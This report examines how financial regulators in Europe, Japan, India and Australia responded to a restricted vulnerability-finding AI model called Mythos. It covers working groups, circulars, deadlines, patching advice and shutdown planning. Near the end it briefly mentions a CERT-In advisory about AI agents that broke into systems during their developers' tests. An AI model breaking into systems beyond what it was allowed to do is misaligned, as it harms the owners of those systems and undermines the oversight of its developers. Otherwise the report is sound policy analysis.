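European bank supervisors reacted more calmly than the cyber agencies. Sims reports in *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* that BaFin, Germany's financial watchdog, told Reuters that financial firms should be ready to fix newly discovered flaws quickly. The advice was sensible whether or not Anthropic was exaggerating. The German Banking Association was consulting its members' cyber experts and the finance ministry, and expected a series of software updates soon.

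The ECB, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began by asking banks whether they knew about the threat from Mythos and could respond to it, according to *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026). Three supervisory sources said they were not yet overly concerned and were assessing Mythos through their existing checks on cyber resilience. Supervisors did not need a new rule because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to manage and test the security of their technology.

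Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, was similarly relaxed. He said the model was not causing panic and that, although everyone was trying to get access, it was right to limit it for now. Sewing had a reason to reassure customers and investors, but he was also defending a restriction that put his bank at a disadvantage to American competitors.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, wanted that restriction relaxed. Koranyi reports that its president, Joachim Nagel, called Mythos a "double-edged sword" in a speech in Rome on April 21. In Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), he argues that all relevant institutions should have access, partly to avoid distorting competition. On April 29 the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, told Becker that European banks needed the model to protect themselves, and urged the EU to request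 it from Anthropic or the Trump administration. Persuading Anthropic might not have been enough, because the White House asked the company that spring not to distribute Mythos more widely.

The ECB's calm and the Bundesbank's urgency are compatible. A supervisor doesn't need Mythos to check whether a bank installs updates promptly, but a bank needs it, or a similar model, to search its own software for the flaws Mythos would find. Project Glasswing's partners could fix browsers and operating systems for everyone, but nobody outside a German bank was likely to examine its old, custom-built payment systems. Schneier and Lie had identified such systems as a weak point in April.

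The ECB later became more worried. The Next Web reports that the ECB convened euro-area banks after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software widely used in the eurozone. Start Magazine's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reports that Frank Elderson, one of the ECB's senior supervisors, warned banks that the model could radically change financial cybersecurity. Flaws in the banks' own software were a much better reason for alarm than Anthropic's general claims about operating systems and browsers.

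### Did Europe need the model?

The Next Web argued that until European agencies could see what Mythos had found, they could not assess whether their own systems were affected or begin repairs. This criticism is partly misdirected, because giving ENISA the model would not automatically have given it a list of the flaws already found. Anthropic reports flaws to the people who maintain the software, and a fix for Linux protects a hospital in Lyon as much as one in Ohio, once someone installs it.

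The argument is stronger for software that few people use outside Europe, such as national tax systems or the programs of a regional bank. American partners have little reason to look for flaws in it. An attacker with a comparable model might look for them, and European defenders without such a model would have to search with weaker tools.

Officials at the May hearing thought the debate focused too much on Mythos. Despina Spanou, a senior official in the Commission's technology department, wanted to "de-mystify the myth that this discussion is all about Mythos". She said governments should not forget the basic measures that already protect systems from attack. NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services, illustrates her point. Member states can implement it without Anthropic's permission, but only 21 of the 27 had passed national laws to do so, according to the European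 Cyber Security Organisation.

Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same hearing that companies were already finding and fixing their own flaws with less sophisticated models that anyone could buy. He expected a few painful years, but not a "doomsday".

The Commission's action plan supports Spanou's view in one respect. The plan, written two months before the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, advised organisations to improve basic security, manage their risks and use available AI tools, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws faster. A test result would probably not have changed that advice, but it might have changed how urgently banks and utilities followed it and which systems they repaired first.

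However, basic security cannot replace access for the AI Office, which has to judge whether a developer has assessed its model's risks properly and whether the safeguards work. Good security at a hospital reduces the damage if a safeguard fails, but regulators can find out whether the safeguard works only by testing the model or trusting someone who has.

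## Japan and India: finance ministers act before anyone at home has tested the model

The finance ministers of India and Japan met their countries' banks on April 23 and 24, just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. No organisation in either country had publicly said it was using the model. Both governments had to rely on Anthropic's account, the British test results and what other officials told them. They chose different methods. Japan brought banks, technology suppliers and AI developers together in one group, and its largest banks were soon promised access to Mythos. Indian regulators issued a series of written instructions, and the central bank set a deadline.

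### What Katayama knew on April 24

Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister for both finance and financial services, met on April 24 with a group that included the governor of the Bank of Japan, a senior figure from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and the heads of the three "megabanks", Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui. The Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises Japanese banks, hosted the meeting. According to the FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she told reporters afterwards that this was "a threat that is already upon us", and cited recent discussions at the G7, the G20 and the IMF.

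The G7, G20 and IMF were overlapping sources, since every G7 country belongs to the G20 and every G20 country belongs to the IMF. Katayama may have heard the same worried colleagues at all three. Few of them had direct evidence, since Britain was unusual in having tested the model.

Katayama assumed that an attack would cause prolonged disruption, but said "we do not yet know exactly where or how that disruption would materialize". The megabanks had told her that they were collecting all the information they could, and that there were limits to what a single bank could find out.

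Her case for acting was mostly about how bad an attack on banks would be, not how likely it was. Financial systems are closely connected and work in real time, so trouble at one firm can quickly shake markets and confidence. Almost everyone in Japan has a financial account linked to public systems. This is a good reason to take any major cyber threat to banks seriously, whether or not Anthropic is right about Mythos, but it doesn't help a bank decide how much to spend.

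A reporter asked whether Japan would try to restrict such models. Katayama doubted that it could, because a future system might be open to everyone, as Linux is. She also thought that models this capable might be useful for defence.

### Thirty-six organisations, including the sellers

Katayama proposed a working group, which she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing, and everyone at the meeting agreed to it. Unlike Project Glasswing, the Japanese group offered its members only meetings and no access to a model.

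The forum has 36 member entities and is chaired by Osamu Terai, Mizuho's head of information security, according to Okasaka in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. The Financial Services Agency lists the members in *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting* (2026). Only six are individual financial institutions, while twelve are technology companies, including Anthropic's Japanese unit, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and Japanese suppliers such as Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and NTT Data. Industry associations represent smaller firms, from regional banks to credit cooperatives.

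The banks needed Anthropic's rough count of the flaws it had reported to software makers and how many more were waiting, to help them estimate how many security updates to expect and when. Anthropic did not know the banks' own systems, but the Japanese suppliers did.

But nearly every technology company in the group stood to gain if banks took the threat seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models that can search for flaws, and the Japanese suppliers are paid to install the fixes. OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic and might have corrected an exaggerated claim about Mythos, but they had less reason to challenge the general idea that frontier models change everything for banks. The FSA does not disclose what members said at the meetings, citing the sensitivity of cybersecurity information, so outsiders can't tell how much of the group's advice came from companies that stood to gain.

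The group's main product is public, though, and contains little obvious salesmanship. The group first met on May 14. Eight days later the FSA sent financial firms a request with nine measures, published in English as the Financial Services Agency's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions* (2026). A Bank of Japan executive director also signed the Japanese original. The FSA doesn't tell banks to buy or use a frontier model in any of the measures. It does suggest cloud-based firewalls, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell, and tell banks to make sure their suppliers have enough staff to install updates, but both would be sensible advice even if no supplier had taken part.

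Citing the test by Britain's AI Security Institute, the Financial Services Agency also cautions in the request that nobody has yet established whether frontier models can successfully attack well-defended systems. Anthropic had no commercial reason to want that caution included. The agency concludes that banks should keep working on the basics in its existing cybersecurity guidelines. This position is more measured than Katayama's remarks in April, and it represents the British results more accurately than the British regulators' statement did a week earlier. Japan's AI Safety Institute was also in the working group, but the request mentions no Japanese test.

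*金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* (柏村, 2026), a research report on the request, reaches a similar view. It advises banks to assume that attackers will search faster and to speed up their own response, without fearing AI excessively.

The developers did find customers among Japan's banks. *Japan's Megabanks Look to OpenAI to Build an Unbreakable Cyber Fortress* (Chaiyaporn, May 30) describes the largest banks turning to OpenAI to find weaknesses in their networks. By August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) was reporting partnerships with Google and Anthropic. The banks might have bought these services without the working group, since they had asked for ways to defend themselves before it existed.

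### Permission to switch off

The request prepares banks for the many security updates that software makers will publish at once if AI finds thousands of flaws. Each bank will then have to decide what to install first. The FSA thought it unrealistic to expand IT staff much in a short time, so it told banks to choose their most important systems, starting with those that outsiders can reach, such as internet banking, and to concentrate staff there. It also told them to close unneeded network connections, replace software its maker no longer supports, and check that maintenance contracts cover nights and holidays.

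The FSA gave about one month as a general guideline. It named no penalty and did not ask firms to report back.

Banks normally test an update at length before installing it. Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) told them to weigh the risk of a failure against the risk of an attack on the unpatched system, and to consider testing less. It warned top executives that less testing could cause more outages.

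It also asked them to consider deliberately shutting down important systems if the danger became serious enough, and to write the criteria and procedures in advance. In June, Masahiko Kato, who chairs the Japanese Bankers Association and runs Mizuho Bank, prepared the public for this by saying that banks might suspend services such as ATMs to protect customers' assets (Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks*, 2026). According to the same report, some people in cybersecurity thought the wider reaction to Mythos was overblown.

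Terai explained the reasoning in an August interview with the broadcaster TBS, *「ミュトス」など最先端AIの脅威が迫る*. Banks had always treated keeping their systems running as an absolute rule, but attacks had become so fast that a bank might need to shut down, secure its systems and then reopen. TBS simulated an attack on a fictional bank, in which an AI started from a branch computer and locked a head-office machine within minutes. The simulation shows why a bank would want to agree on its shutdown rules beforehand, although it was staged and is not evidence that the same attack would work against Mizuho.

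In July, 髙岡's *危険すぎるAI｢ミュトス｣登場で金融庁がシステム停止も認める方針転換！* (2026), in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, reported that these preparations were rumoured to cost several hundred billion yen (a few billion dollars), an unaudited figure, and that the burden could push regional banks into mergers. Yellow's *Japan's Megabanks Brace For Claude Mythos Cyberattacks This Fall*, citing Nikkei Asia, adds that the megabanks were reworking digital plans meant to cut costs and raise revenue.

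The flood of updates came, as the FSA had expected. In September, Toyo Keizai's *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣* (北山, 2026) described an explosive rise in published flaws since Mythos appeared, and a growing sense among banks' security staff that a deliberate shutdown could happen at any time. To foresee this workload, the FSA had to believe that AI would find many more flaws, which was the best-supported part of Anthropic's announcement, but not that Mythos could break into a megabank.

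### Access by way of the US Treasury

Japan's three megabanks learned that they would get Mythos while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was visiting Tokyo, in the week of the working group's first meeting. FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*, citing Nikkei and Reuters, reported that the banks expected access by the end of May, after security vetting and agreements with Anthropic.

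Bessent's role is unusual. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* describes the arrangement as closer to American statecraft than to ordinary sales, and reports complaints from European capitals. Because the White House was resisting wider distribution of Mythos, Japan's good relations with Washington may have mattered more than any case its regulators could have made for needing the model.

Enterprise DNA, a less authoritative source, says the banks did gain access at the end of May. If so, they may have had it for only about two weeks before an American order of June 12 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models.

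Mythos's findings in the banks' systems are not public, and Project Glasswing's terms limit what partners can disclose. The browser maker Mozilla announced that it had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in a single pass through Firefox, but it had to send those fixes to millions of users anyway. A bank that repairs its own payment system has no reason to announce the repair, which could show attackers where it had been weak. The FSA may have learned more in private, but the public cannot judge from this case whether access was worth pursuing.

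Smaller banks also got no direct benefit from access. At the April press conference, a reporter asked how the government would help regional banks and credit cooperatives, which might be more vulnerable. Katayama replied that the FSA supervised all of them and could not allow a loss of confidence, but she offered no specific help. The smaller banks had representatives in the working group and received the same nine measures. They could benefit if the megabanks found flaws in software that many banks share.

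### India: a meeting and a run of instructions

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the country's commercial banks on April 23. Officials from the Reserve Bank of India, the cyber agency CERT-In and the body that runs the country's retail payment systems also took part. Sitharaman called the threat from the latest AI model "unprecedented", according to the public broadcaster's report, *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (News On AIR, 2026).

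The Indian finance minister's instructions were mostly about sharing information. She wanted banks to report suspicious activity immediately to CERT-In and other authorities, and proposed a system for banks and agencies to exchange warnings in real time. She also asked the Indian Banks' Association to organise a joint response to attacks, and told banks to hire the best security specialists available. Sharing warnings is useful even when nobody has tested the model, because a bank that detects a new kind of attack can alert the others before it reaches them.

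Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* says the government's assessment drew on industry discussion of Mythos and similar models, and quotes Anthropic's April 7 technical note. Officials had also asked Anthropic for answers, according to Vision IAS's *FM Sitharaman assesses Mythos risk on banking sector* (2026). Officials said existing banking systems remained secure for now. They may have meant only that they knew of no successful attack, since nobody had used Mythos to search those systems for vulnerabilities.

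CERT-In published a high-severity advisory on April 26. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* reports that the advisory named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that could find flaws, develop exploits and scout targets without human direction. *India Raises the Alarm* (Kumar, 2026) quotes the agency as warning that such models were "lowering the barrier to orchestrating complex cyber attacks". On May 25, CERT-In (2026) published a 38-page blueprint for reducing exposure to AI-assisted attacks. The blueprint ends with a recommended timetable for implementing it.

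The securities regulator, SEBI, went further by naming Mythos in the title of its May 5 circular, *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026). The circular went to the whole securities industry, from stock exchanges to individual investment advisers. SEBI called it an advisory but issued it under its statutory powers, and parts of it read as orders. For example, eligible firms "shall expedite" joining a shared centre that monitors the market for attacks around the clock. SEBI also set up a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, to study the risks from AI models, share warnings and review the security of outside suppliers.

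SEBI told firms to install the latest software updates immediately, but also to document, review and rigorously test every change to their systems, however minor. A firm with hundreds of updates waiting can't easily do both. The FSA had recognised this conflict and told banks to decide how much testing they could give up, whereas SEBI left each firm to work this out for itself.

### The Reserve Bank's deadline

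The RBI sent its first advisory to commercial banks on April 27 and a second to payment companies on June 1. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) goes through the contents clause by clause. Six clauses are about defending against attackers who use AI. Banks should assume that an intruder will get in, repair exposed systems faster, keep lists of the components in their software, and practise with simulated attacks. When a bank decides not to fix a flaw promptly, it should record and approve the exception.

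The other thirteen clauses concern the bank's own use of AI. In them, the RBI asks the bank to keep an inventory of its important AI systems, log what those systems do, limit AI agents' access and assess outside AI suppliers. These are reasonable precautions, but a bank could follow all thirteen and be no better protected against a criminal with Mythos. The RBI used the alarm over one model to address a much wider set of AI risks.

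By June 30, banks and other firms that the RBI regulates had to compare their existing defences with what the RBI expects, get their board's approval for this gap assessment, and complete a plan with dates for closing the gaps. Outlook Business' *RBI moves to shield banks from emerging AI threats* reported the requirement in June, citing Business Standard. KPMG's summary of the clauses doesn't include this date, so the RBI may have set it separately. Banks had at most nine weeks from the first advisory, and payment companies had about four from theirs.

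Board approval makes it harder for directors to say later that they didn't know about a weakness. A dated plan also gives the RBI something to check at its next inspection, which neither the FSA's request nor the British joint statement did.

### Testing for a model that nobody could use

Indian firms had to assess a threat from a model that most of them could not run. The payment companies Paytm, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic for access, but most Indian applicants were still waiting in June, according to the newsletter All About Fintech (2026). A few Indian organisations were due to get Mythos when Anthropic expanded its programme that month. Shortly before the American order, RBI deputy governor Swaminathan J said the central bank would decide how to use the opportunity "once this opportunity opens up", according to Free Press Journal's *RBI says it is prepared for cybersecurity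 threats from Mythos AI*.

Much of the assessment did not require Mythos. A bank can count the old systems that no longer get security updates, measure how long it takes to install a fix, find out which suppliers have access to its network, and hire people to attack its systems. The results show where a stronger attacker would probably succeed, even if nobody knows exactly how strong that attacker will be.

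Public models offered a closer substitute for Mythos. All About Fintech reports that the IT companies Infosys and TCS were using Claude Opus 4.7, which is publicly available, to test systems including Finacle, the core banking software at many Indian institutions. Attackers can probably find any flaw that Opus finds in Finacle, and fixing it once helps every bank that uses the software. But if Opus finds nothing, banks learn little about what Mythos would find.

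Qualys, which sells tools for managing software flaws, makes a stronger case for public models in *CERT-In's AI Vulnerability Blueprint* (2026). It points out that AISI found GPT-5.5 statistically tied with Mythos Preview on expert-level cyber tests. India had lost some defensive access in June, but attackers still had similarly capable public models. The comparison fits the early version of Mythos better than the stronger one Anthropic gave its partners, so a test with GPT-5.5 could still have missed flaws that the later version would find.

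It is not clear that regulators required banks to test their defences with AI-led attacks. The newsletter All About Fintech describes such tests as one of the RBI's three main obligations, and argues that a bank that keeps AI out of its systems can't comply. In KPMG's reading, the RBI asks for simulated attacks and expects banks to use AI security tools only under approved and controlled arrangements. SEBI tells firms to use conventional tools and suitable AI-based ones "where possible", which is less demanding than the newsletter's account of the RBI's rules. A bank that read only the newsletter might have hurried to connect a public model to its systems, which the RBI's controls were meant to prevent.

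Such a connection can expose confidential code or customer data to the model's developer. A bank could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but the test would probably be weaker, since GLM-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.5 on CAISI's browser exploits.

### What the paperwork produced

All About Fintech expected every firm to meet the deadline but thought this would prove very little. A policy document can describe the threat correctly, list the right controls and win the board's approval without showing whether the bank can stop an attack. The newsletter suggested that boards ask for completed test results instead of plans for tests, and that each repair have a named person and a date. It also complained that some fintech companies answer to three to five regulators on cyber matters, whose requirements overlap but aren't identical, so one company might have to write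 several versions of the same assessment.

On June 30, the day the plans were due, the RBI published the results of a survey for its *Financial Stability Report*. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Cyber Attacks Identified as Major Threat to Indian Banking System* (2026), the survey covered 43 institutions, many of which were still at an early stage of preparing for AI-specific threats. This contrasts with Swaminathan's statement earlier in the month that the RBI was fully prepared, although he was speaking for the central bank and the survey was about the firms it supervises. Outlook Business' *AI-enabled cyber attacks emerge as most important near-term challenge* reports better results for routine work, such as searching for flaws and testing defences, but weaker ones for staff training. The institutions ranked AI-enabled attacks as the most important near-term threat, and the regulators'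 warnings, which they had been reading for two months, may have influenced that ranking.

The survey came too early to show whether the plans led to repairs. Old systems are the hardest to repair, because many small banks depend on software that its maker no longer supports or that they can't switch off long enough to update. A gap assessment can identify these systems, but replacing them is expensive and takes years. *The Making of a Mythos*, a paper from the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes unequal access to such models and similarly urges India to modernise or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure.

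SEBI's task force has a clearer public record. SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha* portal carries guidance on reporting incidents, notices about notable attacks, and CERT-In's advisories. One, from October, concerns AI agents that broke into systems during their developers' tests. Another, dated November 5, warns of increasing AI-driven attacks on financial firms by a group called Crafty Falcon. The portal is at least one working channel for the warnings Sitharaman wanted shared between agencies and firms, though it is slower than the real-time exchange she proposed.

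### A forum against a filing date

Japan's approach probably cost more. The reported bill of several hundred billion yen covers work on systems, while the visible cost in India was the time of boards, compliance staff and consultants. No comparable total is available for India, where banks that acted on their plans will have spent far more than the plans cost to prepare.

Japan's FSA gave banks advice on difficult choices. It told them which systems to repair first, accepted that quicker updates would cause some failures, and asked them to prepare to shut down services that customers use every day. It could do this partly because the people who run and repair the systems had taken part in the discussions. Indian firms got more documents and instructions, but less help in choosing between them. But the RBI got a written commitment from each firm's board, while the FSA's published request gave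 it no list of which banks had done the work.

The two regulators could easily combine their methods. The FSA could ask each bank for a short, dated plan covering the systems it has chosen to protect first, and the RBI could bring software suppliers together to agree on how much testing an urgent update needs. Neither step would require access to Mythos.

On November 6, the day after CERT-In's warning about Crafty Falcon, the Japanese government adopted an emergency cybersecurity package after a series of break-ins and customer data leaks. The Financial Services Agency's *現下の情勢を踏まえた金融機関利用者へのお願い* (2026) asks bank customers to be careful with links in emails, stop reusing passwords and turn on stronger login protection, but does not attribute the leaks to AI.

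## Australia: supervisory letters to the whole financial sector

Australia's two main financial regulators wrote to all the firms they oversee within about a month of the Mythos announcement. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which makes sure that banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) funds stay sound, sent its letter on April 30. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial services firms and polices markets, followed on May 8. Unlike India's central bank, neither regulator set a deadline. The letters drew mostly on an earlier review, a cyber agency's web pages and existing law, and very little on the announcement itself.

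### What Australian officials had in April

A week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Australia signed an agreement under which the company promised to share findings on new capabilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute and to take part in joint evaluations. But Capital Brief's *Australia’s big banks, super funds in high level talks over Anthropic’s Mythos* reported in mid-April that nobody in Australia had early access to the model, although APRA and ASIC were already discussing it with large banks and funds.

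The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that also gives official cyber security advice, did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether it had sought access, according to Information Age's *Claude Mythos AI spurs cyber warnings for Australian firms*. The Star's *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson said only that officials were working with companies like Anthropic to stay aware of emerging vulnerabilities.

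### APRA's letter: an old review and one new paragraph

In late 2025 APRA reviewed how 11 large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees used AI and controlled its risks. Most of the April letter reports its findings. APRA (2026) saw firms trialling or introducing AI for loan applications, insurance claims and fraud detection, but few had put their AI governance into practice. Some relied on one supplier for many uses, and few had tested how they would replace a critical supplier. Many internal auditors lacked the skills to examine AI systems.

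Most of APRA's expectations follow from those findings, and APRA could have set them even if Anthropic had never built Mythos. Boards should understand AI well enough to challenge their managers. Firms should keep an inventory of their AI tools, involve people in high-risk decisions, trace their suppliers' suppliers and monitor important systems continuously.

APRA mentions Mythos in one paragraph of the letter. It was talking to firms about the possible increase in cyber threats from such models, and had heard "clear recognition" from them that they needed a step change in their defences. It suggested that they might use AI to find and fix flaws, and referred them to ASD's advice. In the next paragraph it stressed installing security updates on time. The announcement added urgency and the link to ASD, but the concern about updates was not entirely new. In the attachment to the letter, APRA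 reported that the reviewed firms' update schedules did not consistently match the faster threat.

The press release gave Mythos more prominence than the letter did. In it, APRA itself called for the step change that the letter had attributed to firms, and said it expected models like Mythos to increase the probability, speed and scale of attacks. Someone who read only the release could easily have thought the whole letter was a response to Anthropic. Combining the two subjects had a practical advantage, since the finished review probably explains how APRA could send such a detailed letter 23 days after the announcement.

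### Vendor presentations, and APRA's own evidence

APRA criticised boards for "an overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries", without enough examination of risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. APRA's own evidence on Mythos was not obviously better. The letter's only footnote cites a page that ASD published on April 9, two days after the announcement. ASD (2026) based that page largely on a blog post by Anthropic, the model's vendor, and attributed the claim about long-hidden flaws to the company.

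APRA could reasonably argue that banks should install updates faster even if Anthropic exaggerated, whereas a board that lets an AI system process loans needs to know how well that system works. APRA had also been in contact with other government agencies, which may have told it more in private. But it did not cite the test of Mythos that Britain's AISI had published two weeks earlier.

Therese McCarthy Hockey, who signed the letter, gave a fuller account in a speech on June 24. She acknowledged that people had asked whether the Mythos announcement was a hoax or "just great PR". She said APRA was confident, "on the good authority of our security agency peers", that frontier AI was a paradigm shift. She added that AISI's testing had confirmed that Mythos could by itself link minor vulnerabilities into a major breach, but she did not mention the limits AISI had attached to that result.

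So APRA mainly trusted the security agencies. It could do little else without its own testers, but it would probably question a board that mainly trusted someone else's assessment of the company's AI systems.

### Where the technical advice came from

ASD's April 9 page gave demanding advice, though it was written in two days. It told organisations to adopt a "patch every day mentality" and to consider installing every update regardless of its severity rating, because attackers can combine minor flaws. It also suggested they reconsider how long they test updates, and use cloud software so that the supplier does the patching. It mostly referred readers to existing ASD manuals for the details.

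The agency had more evidence when it wrote an update, dated April 30, although ASD later gave the date as May 8. The update cited AISI's test and Mozilla's Firefox fixes (ASD, 2026). It also noted Mozilla's observation that Mythos had found many more flaws, but all of familiar classes.

ASD went beyond this evidence in two places. It acknowledged that AISI's test networks were undefended, but concluded that well-implemented controls "remain an effective friction" against AI-enabled attacks. That is probably true, but a test without those controls cannot show it. ASD also treated Mythos's difficulties with industrial systems as reassuring, which AISI had specifically warned against.

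ASD's other exaggeration made the threat look worse. It wrote that cheap open-weight models could already reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws. This probably refers to Aisle's experiment, but ASD left out that Aisle had told the models where to look. ASD also warned organisations not to assume that attackers would be many months behind the frontier.

By then ASD had also softened its main instruction, from patching every day to patching "promptly".

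### ASIC's letter

ASIC had no recent review of firms' AI use to report. Its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026), signed by commissioner Simone Constant, gives firms twelve steps, six of which repeat ASD's update almost word for word. The other six concern cyber plans, decision-making, critical systems, staff access, outside suppliers and managing updates. On updates, ASIC asks firms to consider the "challenges daily patching may present" for testing and governance. This looks like a response to ASD's original advice, which could cause outages if a firm rushed untested changes into a trading or payment system.

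The letter does not name a model or cite a test. ASIC says its expectations "are not new" but that the environment has changed, so the announcement affected the letter's timing much more than its contents. The commentator Nayyar (2026), in *Cyber and AI*, described the advice as going "back to the future".

ASIC told firms not to "wait for perfect clarity". This advice is a sensible answer to the evidence dilemma when the recommended action is cheap and worthwhile however capable Mythos is, such as removing unused accounts. The advice is weaker for an expensive project, such as replacing an old trading system early, because the right amount to spend depends on how likely an attack has become.

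ASIC's publicity was more dramatic than its letter. ASIC said in the letter that it was not calling for "panic or reactive overreach", but its press release named Claude Mythos and quoted Constant as saying the clock was "at a minute to midnight". Murdoch's *Australia regulator calls for urgent cybersecurity action to counter Mythos* reports that she told Reuters she worried about "someone in a garage somewhere" combining weaknesses into an attack. In its update, ASD judged that the cost and computing needed to run a frontier-level system might still be beyond most individuals, though it expected this to change rapidly. A small broker who read both Constant's remarks and the ASD update might have trouble deciding how soon to prepare for attacks by individuals.

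Shemara Wikramanayake, chief executive of the bank Macquarie, told Reuters that firms outside Project Glasswing were "having to figure out where we may have vulnerabilities that are not covered", while Anthropic's partners could search for them with Mythos itself.

### What the letters can compel

Neither letter created a new rule, and APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". Its power comes from prudential standards that already bind the firms it supervises. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI governance* explains the two that matter most here. CPS 234, on information security, requires firms to maintain defences "commensurate with their threat environment", in the law firm's words, and to tell APRA about a material security incident within 72 hours. CPS 230, on operational risk, requires firms to keep critical operations within set tolerance levels during severe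 disruptions. It also bars them from depending on a supplier unless they can still meet their own obligations.

Because of the word "commensurate", the standard requires more of firms as attackers improve, even though its text stays the same. Britain's existing rules work the same way. APRA was more explicit than the British authorities about the consequences, warning that firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity would face "stronger supervisory action" and, where appropriate, enforcement. *APRA's AI letter* (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes the letter as APRA's first published set of expectations specific to AI. APRA would presumably still have to show that a firm had breached a standard, but the firm could no longer plausibly say that it didn't know what its supervisor wanted.

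ASIC relies on the general duties attached to a financial services licence, so it doesn't need a law about AI to act against a firm with poor defences. A court had recently ordered FIIG Securities to pay A$2.5 million over cyber security failures, in a case brought under those general duties, according to *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). In its letter, ASIC cites the judgment for the principle that cyber risk management must be "demonstrably effective" and proportionate to the business.

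ASIC's most specific demand was that each firm's board and risk committee discuss the letter. The letter words this as a request ("please ensure"), while the press release says firms "are required" to do it. Neither document cites a legal power to require this, so the press release may overstate the obligation. In practice, few boards would refuse. But neither regulator asked firms to report back, so both would have to find out which firms had acted through ordinary supervision.

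### "Not years, it is months"

The advice gained international backing on June 22, when the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published a joint call to action. They expected frontier models to exceed "current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026).

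The agencies cited no test, incident or data for this forecast. They also didn't specify what the models would be able to do or whose expectations they meant, so it would be hard to judge later whether the forecast was right. It is most useful as a sign of how worried the agencies were, since six officials from five countries probably would not have signed it lightly.

The agencies may have had better evidence than they published. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to the Australian government and some Australian companies at the start of June, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic’s restricted AI model* cites a Financial Times report that the expansion covered the whole Five Eyes alliance. Some of the agencies could therefore have used Mythos before they signed,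 although the American export order followed within days.

McCarthy Hockey quoted the forecast in her speech two days later to show how deep the concern was. But the head of ASD's cyber centre was one of the signatories, and APRA was already relying on ASD. These sources therefore overlapped, much as Katayama's had in Japan.

The agencies told leaders to reduce their exposure to outside networks, speed up updates, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that these actions "are not new". They also urged organisations to use AI in their defences, though this does not have to mean a model like Mythos. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Home Affairs told Australian government bodies in May that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected.

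### Nine roundtables

APRA and ASIC followed their letters with nine roundtables in June and July, supported by ASD. More than 600 people attended from over 380 organisations, which ranged from large banks to mortgage brokers and included important suppliers. The industry associations that attended represented more than 70,000 members. APRA and ASIC published a summary, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), in August.

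All participants agreed that the basics mattered most. They thought that unclear authority during an incident could be as disruptive as a technical weakness, because a fast attack leaves little time to ask the board. They also worried about depending on the same cloud, payment and AI providers. Many were interested in using AI for defence, but said that few organisations could yet do so in a controlled and measurable way. This tempers McCarthy Hockey's claim in June that "nothing will achieve this faster than AI", where "this" meant finding and fixing flaws before criminals use them.

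Boards had become more engaged since the spring, and for many of them Anthropic's post about Mythos had been a "crystallising moment". In April APRA had complained that boards relied too much on what vendors told them. A vendor's post had now drawn their attention to cyber security, which years of official guidance had apparently failed to do.

The meetings also helped smaller firms directly, because some of the more advanced firms offered to share what they knew and later arranged practical workshops. McCarthy Hockey wanted firms with early access to frontier models to pass on what they learned too, although the terms of Project Glasswing limit what its members can disclose. Competition law is another obstacle, so the regulators told firms that plan to share commercially sensitive information to apply to the competition authority, which also attended the roundtables, for an exemption.

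The August paper ends by asking boards whether they have decided in advance who can shut down a system, and whether they have tested that decision under pressure. It also asks whether the firm can find and fix critical flaws quickly enough, and what happens if a supplier shared by many firms fails. The regulators consider it a priority gap if a board would first debate such decisions during an incident. Japan's Financial Services Agency had taken a similar view of shutdowns in May.

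The paper refers boards to a longer guide dated August 5 by ASD and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (ASD and AICD, 2026). The guide puts reducing exposure and fixing flaws first, followed by old systems and access controls, with AI for defence only in the medium term. It also includes the question of whether a firm could still respond if attacks took hours instead of days.

### What nobody counted

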